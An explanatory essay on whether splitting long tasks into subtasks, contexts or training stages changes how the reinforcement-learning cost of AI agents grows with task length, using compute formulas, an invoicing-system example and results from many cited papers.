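# Does splitting long tasks into subtasks change how the cost of training AI agents grows with task length?

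## What training an agent on long tasks costs, and what splitting the task could change

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by taking a sequence of actions, such as running a command, reading the output, and editing a file, until it finishes or exhausts its budget. Developers improve agents partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, an automatic check scores the result, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Long tasks make this training more expensive because each attempt takes more computation and fewer attempts succeed. One proposed remedy is to split a long task into short subtasks that the agent learns and carries out separately. It is an open question whether splitting makes training cost grow more slowly with task length or only moves the cost elsewhere. Forecasts of how soon agents could take on month-long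 projects depend on the answer.

Task length here means the task's horizon, H, which is the number of sequential decisions or actions it takes to get from start to completion. This definition comes from *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long-running agents. H is a property of the task. It differs from the number of tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads and writes) that an agent uses, and from the context, which is the text a model can read at one moment. It also differs from the "time horizon" that evaluators measure, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate.

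The running example is an invoicing system built in 20 pieces. The database tables come first, then the code that reads and writes them, then the tax rules, and so on up to the web pages and the final deployment. Each piece after the first uses earlier ones, so a badly chosen column in piece 1 can make piece 14 fail. Counting each piece as one step gives H = 20.

### The training loop

Training repeats a short cycle. The agent makes an attempt, or "rollout", which is one complete run at the task. A checker, often a suite of tests, returns a reward, which in the simplest case is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The algorithm then compares attempts and slightly changes the model's numerical weights before the next cycle.

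A common method for the comparison is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The model makes a group of attempts at the same task, and the algorithm takes each attempt's reward, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation (*DAPO*, 2025). The update then makes the outputs in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely (*COPO*, 2025).

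A group is therefore useful only if it contains both successes and failures. If all eight attempts at a hard question fail, every reward equals the average and the group adds nothing to the update. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) aims to reduce this waste. Suppose the agent gets each piece of the invoicing system right 80% of the time, independently, and the checker scores only the finished project. The whole project then succeeds about 1.2% of the time, and roughly 91% of groups of eight contain no successes. But if the checker scored a single piece, about 83% of groups would contain both successes and failures.

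*Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) fully documents one academic training run on AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. The run made 90 updates, each using 90 tasks with 32 attempts per task, for a total of 259,200 attempts. It processed 3.47 billion tokens and took about 2,690 GPU-hours, or about 37 GPU-seconds per attempt. The attempts were short, averaging 42.5 turns and about 11,000 tokens. Generating attempts usually takes up the largest share of training time. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) collects measurements of that share ranging from about half of each training step to more than 90%.

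### Attempts needed, times the cost of an attempt

Any training bill of this kind factors in the same way:

C(H) = N(H) × c(H) + K(H)

Here C is the total cost of training an agent to a chosen success rate on tasks of horizon H, N is the number of attempts needed, c is the cost of one attempt, and K is the added cost of coordinating multiple agents or training stages. In flat training, where one agent learns the whole task in single continuous attempts, K is zero. In the AppWorld run, N was 259,200 and c was 37 GPU-seconds. The formula predicts nothing by itself, but it helps in evaluating a proposed saving by identifying which term shrinks and whether the reduction grows with H.

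Both N and c rise with length under flat training. An attempt at 20 pieces generates at least 20 times the text of an attempt at one, and each token takes more computation when there is more earlier text to attend to. Waiting for long attempts to finish adds to the cost. *KLong* (2026) describes tasks that can take an agent more than 12 hours and calls end-to-end reinforcement learning on them infeasible. *Scaling to Long Horizons* (Taylor and Taylor, 2026) explains that training chips either sit idle while long attempts finish or continue training, in which case the finished attempts come from an outdated version of the model.

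Rare success is only part of the problem with N. A pass/fail reward carries at most one bit of information however long the attempt is, as *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) explains. An attempt yields the full bit only when success and failure are equally likely; at the 1.2% success rate of the invoicing example, the average is about 0.09 bits, spread over 20 pieces of work. This limits how much the model can learn from an attempt but doesn't determine how much it does learn, so N can't be calculated from it alone. But there is direct evidence that length alone makes training harder. In *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026), Kim, Cho and colleagues kept the decision rules and reasoning the same, varied only the number of actions needed, and found that longer tasks made training severely unstable.

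### A cheaper method or a slower rise

Suppose training cost C follows a power law in task length H, C = a × H^α. A method can lower the constant factor a, which reduces cost by the same proportion at every length, or it can lower the scaling exponent α, which makes cost grow more slowly with length. The two are easy to confuse in an experiment at a single length. The table uses invented numbers, in which flat training costs H² units, one improved method costs a fifth of that, and another has a cost that grows only in proportion to H but has a high overhead.

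| Pieces (H) | Flat training: H² | Constant-factor saving: H²/5 | Lower exponent: 20H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 400 | 80 | 400 |
| 200 | 40,000 | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| 2,000 | 4,000,000 | 800,000 | 40,000 |

At 2,000 pieces, the lower-exponent method needs a hundredth as much training as the flat method, but a researcher who tested only the 20-piece project would conclude that it is useless. A researcher who saw a method give a fivefold saving at one length could also wrongly conclude that it changes how the training needed grows with task length.

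This difference matters a lot for forecasting. A hundredfold increase in the training budget makes tasks ten times longer affordable if the exponent is 2, and a hundred times longer if it is 1. Cutting costs fivefold while the exponent stays at 2 gives a one-time increase in affordable task length of about 2.2 times, after which progress continues at the old rate.

### Three things that go by the name of decomposition

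"Splitting the task" can mean splitting the context, the reward or the training, and a method may split any one of these without splitting the others.

Splitting the context means that the agent periodically starts a new one with a short record of what it has done. Taylor and Taylor describe the usual version, compaction, in which the model writes a summary as the context fills up, then continues working in a new context that opens with that summary. In the invoicing project, the agent would begin piece 12 with a page of notes instead of the full transcript of pieces 1 to 11. This reduces c, the cost of the attempt. But the agent still makes a single attempt at all 20 pieces and receives a single score at the end, and N need not fall unless the shorter context also makes the agent more accurate.

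When only the reward is split, the agent still attempts the whole task, but each part is scored separately. The invoicing system could have separate tests for each piece, so that an attempt that gets 13 pieces right earns more than one that gets 2 right. N can then fall while c stays the same. However, the scores can be hard to obtain. Chen and colleagues recount that the best-known demonstration of step-by-step scoring, on mathematics problems, needed 800,000 human labels, and that much of the later work tries to provide equally dense feedback without them. Automatic scorers may reward steps that only look right.

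Splitting the training means running separate, short training attempts on pieces of the task. An attempt might begin at piece 12, with correct versions of pieces 1 to 11 already in place, and end when piece 12 is done. This can lower both N and c, so it is the main source of hope for a better exponent. Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, an essay from mid-2025, argued that companies were probably already doing something similar by training models to be more robust at the individual tasks within a long job, then using prompting and longer runs to assemble the long behaviour. The argument was based on a few public sentences about how OpenAI trained its Deep Research agent, so it is weak evidence about what any laboratory did.

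Many methods combine the three. *Reasoning Cache* (Wu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to reason for up to 16,000 tokens, summarise, discard the reasoning and continue from the summary. Each stretch of reasoning was rewarded for its own final answer, and training attempts could start from stored summaries. The trained model's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 40% to nearly 70% as its test-time budget grew to about half a million tokens, far more than in any single training attempt. This is a strong result for the combination, but it can't show how much of the gain came from any one of the three.

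Some methods shorten training attempts without a hierarchy. *KLong* cuts attempts off at a time limit and raises the limit in stages. Other groups use a curriculum, which starts with short tasks and lengthens them as the agent improves. If these methods work as well as subagents, the benefit of subagents comes mostly from the shorter horizon rather than from dividing the work.

### Does the cost fall, or does it move?

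Cut a project of H pieces into subtasks of m pieces each, and its training cost becomes

C(H) = (H/m) × N(m) × c(m) + K(H)

N and c now depend on m, which the developer can hold fixed however long the project gets. A project ten times longer has ten times as many subtasks, each needing the same amount of training as before, so the first term grows in proportion to H. This is the linear-growth answer. It may overestimate the growth, because an agent that has learned to write one database query has partly learned to write the next. *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey of hierarchical reinforcement learning (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), lists this kind of reuse among the benefits of hierarchy, along with easier exploration and credit assignment (working out which decisions caused the result). It also notes that hundreds of small steps may reduce to a handful of high-level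 decisions.

The most striking support comes from research on running agents rather than training them. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) derives that if each agent handles a single step and several agents vote on it, the expected cost of a task of s steps grows as s ln s, only slightly faster than linearly. If each agent handles more steps, the cost grows exponentially with the number of steps per agent. However, the derivation assumes the task has already been split into steps, and training may also have to teach agents where to split it, which would add to the cost.

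On the rival view, the moved-cost answer, the saving in the first term is real but K(H) cancels it. The cost could reappear in several places, including the search for a good way to divide the work. Klissarov and colleagues warn that discovering a problem's structure can require more samples and computation than solving the problem undivided, unless the agent reuses that structure on many later tasks. *When to Use Subagents* (2026) proves that dividing a task lowers the total cost of context, or at worst leaves it unchanged, but under the idealised assumption that the full course of the task is known in advance. An orchestrator, the agent that divides the work and combines the results, rarely has that knowledge at the start.

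Training the orchestrator is also expensive, even though it makes few decisions, because testing how well it divided the invoicing system requires running the whole project. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) notes that each attempt includes the work of every subagent, and a group of eight attempts multiplies that work by eight. One of its examples is a C compiler that 16 parallel copies of Anthropic's Claude built over roughly 2,000 sessions. That was an engineering project, not a training run, but a single group of eight training attempts at that scale would take about 16,000 sessions.

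The pieces also have to fit together. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, use "handoff tax" for the reliability lost when one agent passes a compressed account of its work to another. Their own model covers running agents, not training them, but they cite a theoretical result on training by Su and Wu, in which independent subtasks reduce the cost of training and dependent ones add a quadratic penalty as errors propagate. The invoicing project's subtasks are dependent. Subtask rewards can make the fit worse, since an agent rewarded only for finishing piece 3 has no reason to lay out the code so that piece 15 will be easy. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this short-sightedness in their own method. The natural remedy is to train the agents on the whole project so they learn from the faults that training on the pieces left behind, but this brings back the long attempts that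 rarely succeed.

The effect of full-length attempts on the exponent depends on how many are needed. Suppose an attempt at one piece costs 1 unit and each piece needs 1,000 attempts. The pieces of the 20-piece project then cost 20,000 units, and 1,000 full-length attempts, at 20 units each, cost another 20,000. At 200 pieces, if 1,000 full-length attempts are still enough, both amounts rise tenfold and growth stays linear. If the number of full-length attempts needed instead rises in proportion to the project's length, to 10,000, those attempts cost 2 million units and the total is 55 times that of the 20-piece project. The moved-cost answer therefore holds only if overhead grows faster than the project does.

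The most direct test would train agents with and without splitting at several task lengths, to the same success rate on the whole task, and count every attempt by every agent. If the cost of split training rises roughly in proportion to H while the cost of flat training rises more steeply, the linear-growth answer is right. If the two costs keep a fixed ratio, splitting reduces the cost only by a constant factor, and if the ratio narrows, K is reducing the saving. A smaller experiment would train on the subtasks first, then record how many full-length attempts the agent still needs as tasks get longer.

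A test that takes even fewer resources is to check whether a model that can solve the pieces can also solve the whole. *h1* (Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) did this with chains of school mathematics problems in which each problem uses the previous answer. A small model solved 83% of single problems, so it should have solved about 69% of two-problem chains if errors were independent, but it solved only 35%. Reinforcement learning on single problems raised that to only 39%, while a curriculum that went on to train on two-problem chains raised it to 56%. These results favour the moved-cost answer on whether training on the joined task is needed. They don't settle the exponent, because the training chains stopped at five problems and because the curriculum improved the model on five-problem chains while training on those chains alone did not.

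## Calculating the cost of one attempt: one long context against many short ones

We can calculate the cost of one attempt, c(H), by hand because the amount of arithmetic a language model performs depends on its dimensions and on how much text it processes, and hardly at all on the text's content.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass every token through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the token's internal representation by large matrices of learned weights, which takes the same amount of compute regardless of the token's position. Each layer also runs attention, which compares the token with earlier tokens in the context and mixes in information from the relevant ones. Attention takes more compute as the number of earlier tokens grows.

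*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) puts the cost of one token at about 2P + 2Ld × (context length) operations. P is the number of active parameters (those the model uses for each token), L the number of layers, and d the width, meaning how many numbers represent a token inside the model. The first term is one multiplication and one addition per parameter. As for the second, attending to one earlier token takes about 4d operations in each layer, and in a text of T tokens the average token has T/2 others before it. Reading and writing T tokens therefore costs about

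2PT + 2LdT²

The two terms are equal at T = P/(Ld). Below that length, cost is nearly proportional to the amount of text, and well above it, cost is nearly quadratic. In a standard transformer, P is about 12Ld², so the terms are equal at about 12d tokens, which is a longer context in wider models. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) offers a rough check for narrow models. In its measurements of models with up to 750 million parameters, pretraining cost is fairly flat at short contexts and rises noticeably beyond about 8,000 tokens.

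A model with P = 64 billion, L = 80 and d = 8,192 has its crossover at about 98,000 tokens. Suppose each of the 20 pieces of the invoicing system takes 50,000 tokens, counting the code, the agent's reasoning and the output of test runs, so that the whole project takes a million. The table compares one continuous context with ten fresh contexts of 100,000 tokens, each covering two pieces. For now, it ignores any information that has to pass between contexts.

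| Pieces | Tokens | One context (10¹⁸ operations) | Contexts of 100,000 tokens (10¹⁸ operations) | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100,000 | 0.026 | 0.026 | none |
| 20 | 1,000,000 | 1.44 | 0.26 | 5.5-fold |
| 200 | 10,000,000 | 132 | 2.6 | 51-fold |

Going from 20 pieces to 200 multiplies the compute for the single context by 92 and for the split version by 10, so splitting lowers the exponent of c from nearly 2 to 1. At any one length, though, the saving is limited because every token still has to go through the weights. Cutting the million tokens into contexts of 10,000 would reduce compute about 10-fold instead of 5.5-fold, and no finer division could reduce it more than 11-fold.

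### Training passes, caches and sparse attention

Training takes about four times as many operations as the formula gives. The model generates the attempt in one forward pass, and the update then needs a second forward pass and a backward pass, which takes roughly twice as many operations as a forward pass. Both terms in the formula are multiplied equally, so the crossover and the savings in the table don't change. Assuming a chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, one attempt at the 20-piece project would take four hours of chip time in a single context and about 43 minutes in ten contexts.

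The formula also assumes that the model processes each token once. An agent works in turns, and a naive implementation would reread the whole history at every turn. With 200 turns of 5,000 tokens each, it would run about 100 million tokens through the weights instead of one million, and that alone would take nine times the compute of the entire single-context attempt in the table. Prompt caching avoids this by storing the intermediate results for text the model has already read (the "KV cache"). It doesn't remove the quadratic term, because each new token must still attend to the stored ones. The model can also reuse cached results only for text that follows an identical beginning, and only while its weights stay the same. A fresh context with a new brief can therefore reuse little, and attempts after a training update can't reuse anything cached before it.

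Sparse attention weakens the case for splitting much more. In the formula, every token attends to all earlier ones. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on a family of Chinese open-weight models, describes a design that merges the stored entries of neighbouring tokens and, in many layers, lets each new token attend only to a selected few. At a context of a million tokens, the larger model needs 27% as many operations per token as its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, which already used a sparse method. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that in a successor model, lengthening the context 256-fold, from 4,000 tokens to a million, raises the operations needed to generate a token by only a quarter.

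A quadratic term remains even there, because at least one component still scans the full context to choose which entries to attend to, but its coefficient is tiny. If the extra quarter grows linearly with length, a million generated tokens cost about 12% more than they would with no length penalty, and dividing them into ten contexts saves about a tenth. With full attention, the same division cut the cost 5.5-fold. The crossover would move from 98,000 tokens to roughly 8 million, well past the model's million-token limit.

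So the strength of the compute argument for splitting depends on a design choice that developers have been changing quickly. Long single attempts are also practical enough that DeepSeek has built its reinforcement learning system for million-token sequences. Its scheduler can interrupt any job, and restarting interrupted attempts from the beginning would have skewed training toward short answers, because short attempts are more likely to finish before an interruption. The system therefore logs every token so that an attempt can resume where it stopped.

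Operation counts understate how much long contexts slow generation. The chip has to read the cache from memory to generate each token, and a larger cache leaves room for fewer attempts in parallel. With full attention, generation therefore slows as attempts get longer, even when the number of operations still grows almost linearly with length. Newer designs also need much less memory for the cache. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports a main cache of 890 bytes per token, or about 0.9 gigabytes for a million tokens.

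### The orchestrator has a context too

Measure the size of a subtask's context, m, in tokens from here on. Work of T tokens then fills T/m contexts, each costing 2Pm + 2Ldm², for a total of

2PT + 2LdmT

With m fixed, this is linear in T, but it leaves out the orchestrator. If each subtask adds r tokens to the orchestrator's context, counting both the brief it writes and the report it gets back, that context grows to Tr/m tokens. The orchestrator's attention cost is then 2Ld(Tr/m)². Splitting into two levels has divided the quadratic term by (m/r)², but the cost is still quadratic in T.

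That divisor is 10,000 when contexts are 100,000 tokens long and each subtask passes 1,000 tokens through the orchestrator. The orchestrator of the 20-piece project holds only 10,000 tokens, and its attention would not use as much compute as all the subagents' work until the project reached about 2 billion tokens. Its context window would fill long before that. A million-token window is full at 100 million tokens of work, or 2,000 pieces. If the reports have to be ten times longer because the later pieces depend on details of the earlier ones, the window is full at 200 pieces.

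Adding more levels of orchestrators removes the quadratic term altogether. If no agent at any level holds more than 100,000 tokens, each orchestrator handles at most 100 subtasks, and larger projects need further orchestrators above it. Two levels of orchestrators can then cover a billion tokens of work. Each level handles a hundredth as much text as the one below, so the orchestrators together add about 1% to the total, and cost grows linearly however large the project becomes.

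This only works if a report stays the same length however much work it describes. Near the top, a 1,000-token report has to contain everything an orchestrator needs to know about 10 million tokens of work, whereas a report of the same length lower down covers only 100,000 tokens. If reports grow in proportion to the work they describe, the top orchestrator's context grows in proportion to the project and the quadratic term returns. Whether a fixed-length report is enough depends on the task and can't be determined from the cost formula. In the invoicing system, such a report might be enough for the tax rules, because other parts of the system can use them through a few functions. The database tables would be harder to cover, because almost every part of the system uses them.

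### The price of a brief

Each subtask starts in a fresh context, so it needs a brief containing the specification, the conventions and anything else the agent has to know. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Design and Analysis of LLM-Based Algorithms*, worked out how large subtasks should be when every call repeats a prompt of fixed length. If a call's cost grows in proportion to its length, or more slowly, total cost is lowest with the largest subtasks that fit, because splitting only adds copies of the prompt. This applies to anyone paying a flat price per token. If a call's cost is purely quadratic in its length, total cost is lowest when the new text in each subtask is as long as the prompt.

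Transformers fall between the two cases. Substituting the formula for T tokens into the general result gives a best subtask size of √(s² + sP/(Ld)), where s is the length of the brief. For the 64-billion-parameter model with a brief of 10,000 tokens, that is about 33,000 tokens of work per context. Subtasks of 2,000 tokens would take 3.6 times as much total computation as subtasks of the best size, because the agents would spend most of it reading briefs. With a quadratic term as small as the one estimated above for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the best size rises to about 280,000 tokens, and splitting the work this way uses only about 6% less computation than a single million-token context.

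Splitting a task can still be worth the extra cost. When the same researchers had a small model, Llama-3-8B, count the digits in a 200-character string, cutting the string into shorter pieces made the count more accurate but raised the total cost. The waiting time fell only if the calls ran in parallel. In *Subagents vs Agent Skills*, Piriyakulkij, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) found a similar tradeoff in agents. Subagents used more tokens overall, but for the stronger models they usually reduced the longest context any one agent had to handle.

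A brief of fixed length multiplies the compute by a constant factor, but a brief that grows with the project is a second way for quadratic growth to return. Suppose each brief in the invoicing project includes 500 tokens about every piece already finished. Over 20 pieces the briefs add up to 95,000 tokens, under a tenth of the work itself. Over 200 pieces they add up to 9.95 million, about as many as the work. More efficient attention doesn't prevent this, because the model's weights have to process these tokens too. A brief can avoid the problem by listing the files an agent may consult instead of summarizing every piece. The compute then depends on how many earlier pieces each new piece uses, which is a handful in some projects and keeps rising in others.

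### A measured case: the Markovian Thinker

*The Markovian Thinker* (Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest measurement of how short contexts affect training cost. In its method, Delethink, a model reasons about a mathematics problem for up to 8,000 tokens. The training environment then clears the context except for the problem, the first hundred or so tokens of reasoning (which may contain a plan) and the last 4,000 tokens. The model continues for another 4,000 tokens, and the cycle repeats. Five rounds give 24,000 tokens of reasoning, but the context never grows much beyond 8,000. Delethink uses no orchestrator and doesn't split the problem into subtasks.

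Delethink doesn't tell the model what to write down before its context is wiped. The model receives one reward for the final answer, and the algorithm credits that reward to every chunk, so the model has to learn by trial and error to end each chunk with a state it can continue from. In the terms of the previous section, Delethink splits the context but not the reward or the attempt.

The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model this way on about 40,000 competition problems, for 1,000 steps of 1,024 attempts each. They trained a second copy with an ordinary 24,000-token context. The Delethink model scored higher on three sets of competition problems and about the same or slightly better on science questions and coding, which neither copy had trained on. A third copy, limited to 8,000 tokens in total, scored about 5.5 points lower than Delethink, so the later chunks helped. When given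 more tokens at test time than in training, the Delethink model kept improving up to 128,000 tokens, while the ordinary one levelled off near its training limit.

At 24,000 tokens, Delethink was modestly faster, taking 215 seconds per training step against 248.5 for ordinary training. All of the gain came from faster generation. The update was slower (80 seconds against 70) because Delethink processes most tokens twice, once when the model writes them and again when they open the next chunk. For this small model, the double processing cancels the saving in operations up to about 30,000 tokens. Beyond that, Delethink's advantage grows steadily. At an average of about 96,000 tokens, Aghajohari and colleagues estimate that training would take 7 months on one H100 chip with Delethink and 27 with ordinary training. At a million tokens, they calculate a 17-fold reduction in operations.

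The 27-month figure is projected from the time taken by single training steps at the target length. The group never trained the ordinary model at 96,000 tokens because that would have taken too much compute, so the projection assumes that both methods need the same number of steps. The 17-fold figure is for a small, narrow model with full attention. For the 64-billion-parameter model, with the same chunks and the same double reading, the formula gives a break-even point of about 114,000 tokens and a roughly fivefold saving at a million tokens.

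This is very strong evidence about c, because ordinary training time rose quadratically with length and Delethink's rose linearly, as the theory predicts. There is also some evidence about N. With equal numbers of attempts, the split version learned at least as well, so wiping the context did not slow learning at 24,000 tokens. But this evidence about N comes from only one length, and mathematics may suit splitting better than other subjects do, because a solution in progress can often be reduced to a few intermediate results.

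Working in chunks was harder in some of the group's other tests. Chunks of 2,000 tokens did clearly worse throughout training. Large off-the-shelf models, run in chunks without any Delethink training, coped with 7 × 7 crosswords but fell behind on 14 × 14 ones, where the words already filled in can be too long for the carry-over. A software project resembles the large crossword more than the mathematics problem, but it has the advantage that finished code stays on disk, where an agent can reread it by using more tokens.

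### From the cost of an attempt to the number of attempts

Some published estimates of the savings are much larger than these. Meyerson and Qiu (2025), in *Position*, argue that designers of multi-agent systems should study how cost grows with problem size, as computer scientists do for ordinary algorithms. Their unit of work is one run of the model, which produces one token, and they assume that its cost is proportional to the length of the input. They leave out the cost of training because they expect the cost of running a widely used system to be much larger.

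One of the paper's examples is a program of k functions with b bugs. In the first design, a tester and a debugger share a conversation that retains every earlier version of the program, and the debugger rewrites the whole program after each bug. In the second, each agent sees one function at a time. The second design reduces the debugger's work by a factor of bk², or 100,000 for 100 functions and 10 bugs.

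Most of that difference comes from the weakness of the first design. A single agent could remove the factor b by discarding the old versions, and one factor of k by rewriting only the faulty function. The short context itself accounts for the remaining factor of k, which is 100 in this case. Even that factor depends on every function having a complete and correct specification of constant length. The paper states this assumption and calls such a ready-made division an "oracle decomposition".

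In another of their examples, a solution consists of k blocks, and each try at a block has a 50% chance of being right. An agent that regenerates the whole solution every time needs about 2^k tries to get all the blocks right at once, or about a million tries for 20 blocks. An agent that works on each block until it is right needs about two tries per block, or 40 in all. The saving comes from checking each block and has little to do with context length, since an agent working in one long context could use the same check and get the same reduction in tries.

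Through c alone, splitting can lower the exponent by at most one, from 2 to 1, and with the newest sparse attention it saves little below several million tokens. The possible reduction in N has no such limit. In the block example, splitting changes N's growth from exponential to linear, but the example assumes a model that searches without learning and a perfect check on every part. For a model that improves as it trains and has to learn from attempts that mostly fail, the growth of N depends on how learning works, so counting operations is no longer useful for estimating how training cost grows.

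## Models of the learning signal: how many attempts a long task needs

Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right 90% of the time, and one wrong step makes the whole attempt fail. It then succeeds at a 50-step task about 0.5% of the time, and at a 10-step piece of that task about 35% of the time. If every attempt runs to its end, the agent takes about 9,700 steps for each success on the whole task and 29 for each success on a piece. Succeeding once on each of the five pieces therefore takes about 143 steps, 68 times fewer than the whole task. Doubling the task to 100 steps doubles the number of steps needed for the pieces, to 287, but raises the number needed for one full success to about 3.8 million.

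The calculation treats every mistake as permanent, so it underestimates the success rate of an agent that can run tests and fix its mistakes. If the agent repaired nine errors in ten, its effective reliability would be 99% per step, and it would complete the 50-step task about 60% of the time without any splitting. How much an agent needs shorter tasks therefore depends on how often it makes mistakes it can't repair.

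### Starting in the middle

The comparison also assumes that training can start from the middle of the task. To practice steps 41 to 50, the agent must start from a state in which steps 1 to 40 have been done correctly, and this agent reaches that state on its own only 1.5% of the time. In the invoicing project, to practice piece 12, the agent needs the files and database as they would be after pieces 1 to 11 had been completed correctly.

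Restarting from the middle of a task is easy when the task involves only text. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes training that returns to any earlier point in a model's reasoning and resamples from there. The model wrote the earlier text itself, so the restart doesn't put it in an unfamiliar situation. An agent's environment is harder to reset, because a training system can copy a folder of code and a test database but can't undo actions such as sending an email.

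Existing solutions are one source of correct starting points. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) shows a model part of a worked solution and adapts how much it reveals. Its models learned to solve problems that neither imitation nor ordinary reinforcement learning could. *Depth Before Breadth* (2026) does something similar for agents. It starts training late in successful reference attempts, moves the start earlier, and then switches to situations from the agent's own attempts, which may look quite different from the reference ones. *Zero-Search Reinforcement Learning for Slay the Spire 2 with Failure-Driven Restarts* (2026) trains on a card game and restarts only from the learner's own past games. These include failed games, so a later start isn't always easier.

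An agent with a reliable check could also build its own starting points. It would repeat the first ten steps until they passed, save the result and continue from there, reaching the end after about 143 steps on average. Training therefore requires a state that the agent can save and a check at each boundary, but not an orchestrator.

### From success rate to batch size

Steps per success measure how long an agent has to search, not how fast it learns. Motwani and colleagues derive the number of attempts that each training update needs. In their model, the agent gets step j right, given that all earlier steps were right, with probability

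q_j = p × σ_j

p is the agent's reliability on a single problem, and σ_j covers whatever else the jth step of a chain requires, such as keeping track of earlier results. The chain succeeds with probability s_H, the product of the q's, and only a fully correct chain earns a reward. Each σ_j has its own parameters in the model, so practice on chains with fewer than j steps can't improve σ_j.

The training algorithm estimates the gradient, the direction in which to change the weights, by averaging over N attempts. The signal-to-noise ratio is the squared size of the true gradient divided by the variance of the estimate. When this ratio is 1, an update achieves half the improvement that a noise-free estimate would give.

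When successes are rare, they carry nearly all the information. The gradient is then proportional to the success rate s_H, so the squared signal is proportional to s_H². The variance of a rare event is roughly proportional to how often it happens, and averaging over N attempts divides it by N, so the noise is proportional to s_H/N. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore proportional to N × s_H, which is the expected number of successes in a batch. To reach a given ratio, each batch has to contain a certain number of successes.

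In flat training at full length, s_H shrinks exponentially with H, so the batch size has to grow exponentially. The gain from even a noise-free update also shrinks exponentially. Larger steps could recover part of that gain, but they amplify the noise by the same factor.

With a curriculum, the agent trains on chains of length 1, then 2, and so on, moving up when the newest step is reliable enough. To finish with a success rate of c over all H steps, it has to reduce each step's error rate to about ε = −ln(c)/H. Since earlier steps are already reliable when a new one is added, most attempts reach the new step, and success is no longer rare. Towards the end of each stage, failures become the rare and informative events. The signal-to-noise ratio there is proportional to N × ε, where N is the batch size, so N has to grow in proportion to 1/ε, and therefore to H.

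The table applies the paper's formulas to an agent that starts at 90% reliability per step and aims for 90% on the whole task. It shows how many attempts each update needs to reach a signal-to-noise ratio of 1.

| Steps (H) | Full-length training, at the start | Curriculum, at the end of its last stage |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 190 | 430 |
| 100 | 38,000 | 850 |
| 200 | 1.4 billion | 1,700 |

For a 50-step task, the curriculum has no advantage in batch size over full-length training. At 100 steps, it needs about 1/44 as many attempts per update, and at 200 steps, full-length training can't realistically begin.

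N also has to grow only in proportion to H with dense rewards, where the agent is rewarded for each step until its first mistake. The agent gets a clear signal on early steps even when it fails later in the chain. As it improves on those steps, its attempts get further and it can start to learn the later ones. Dense rewards require a check on every step, whereas the curriculum needs only a check on the final answer at each length.

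A flat curriculum therefore avoids exponential growth in the number of attempts without subagents, subtask rewards or fresh contexts, so it is the fair baseline for decomposition. If an experiment compares a hierarchy only with flat training on full-length tasks, any gains might come from shortening the tasks rather than from the hierarchy itself.

The same model gives an estimate of what splitting could add to a curriculum. In a flat curriculum, every attempt starts from step 1, so attempts average H/2 steps. With H stages, one update per stage and batch sizes proportional to H, training takes a total number of steps proportional to H³. If each attempt could start just before the step it is meant to teach, its length would be fixed and the total would be proportional to H². Stages may need more updates as H grows, but that would raise both totals by the same factor. Splitting therefore lowers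 the exponent by one, which saves many steps on long tasks but far fewer than a change from exponential to linear growth would. This advantage disappears when every step uses the same skill, because an attempt of H steps practises the skill H times. Both methods then need a total number of steps proportional to H.

### The price of reliability

If the agent completes each of the invoicing system's 20 subtasks 95% of the time, the whole project succeeds only 36% of the time. For the project to succeed 90% of the time, the agent must complete each subtask 99.5% of the time, or 99.95% if there are 200 subtasks. The allowable failure rate per subtask therefore falls in inverse proportion to the number of subtasks. Because the agent learns from its failures at success rates this high, the attempts needed per subtask rise in proportion to the number of subtasks.

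This undermines the simplest argument for linear growth, which depends on the number of attempts per subtask, N(m), staying constant as the project gets longer. If a project has ten times as many subtasks and each needs ten times as many attempts, the training cost rises a hundredfold.

Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II*, prove that training can sometimes avoid this. Their learner has to predict the final state of a process that applies one fixed rule T times, such as keeping a running total in modular arithmetic. If it splits the process into L blocks, an error rate of 1/(4L) per block is enough for 75% accuracy overall. Training a model on single steps to that standard takes a number of examples proportional to T, which cancels the benefit of working on short problems. Boosting solves this by training several mediocre models, each trained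 mainly on the cases that earlier ones got wrong, and combining their answers by vote. The error rate falls exponentially with the number of models, so high reliability takes fairly little extra training.

If the base model can already solve short blocks with reasonable probability, the method's computation grows roughly linearly with the task length T. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the full task would depend on getting every block right in the same attempt, and the chance of that is exponentially small. The theorem assumes that a checker can verify the state at any point and that each state contains everything relevant about the past. It also assumes that every step follows the same rule, so what the model learns in one block applies to all the others, whereas the pieces of a software project have much less in common.

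An agent can also become more reliable by retrying failed subtasks at run time instead of training longer. If a perfect check follows each subtask and the agent may retry a failure once, a 95% success rate per subtask rises to 99.75%, and the chance that 20 subtasks all succeed is 95%. For 200 subtasks, allowing two retries each raises that chance to about 97.5%. In both cases, retries add only about 5% to the number of subtask attempts at run time. But these figures hold only if failures are independent. An agent that misreads a tax rule will probably misread it again, and any error the check misses carries over into the next subtask.

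### A test with chained arithmetic

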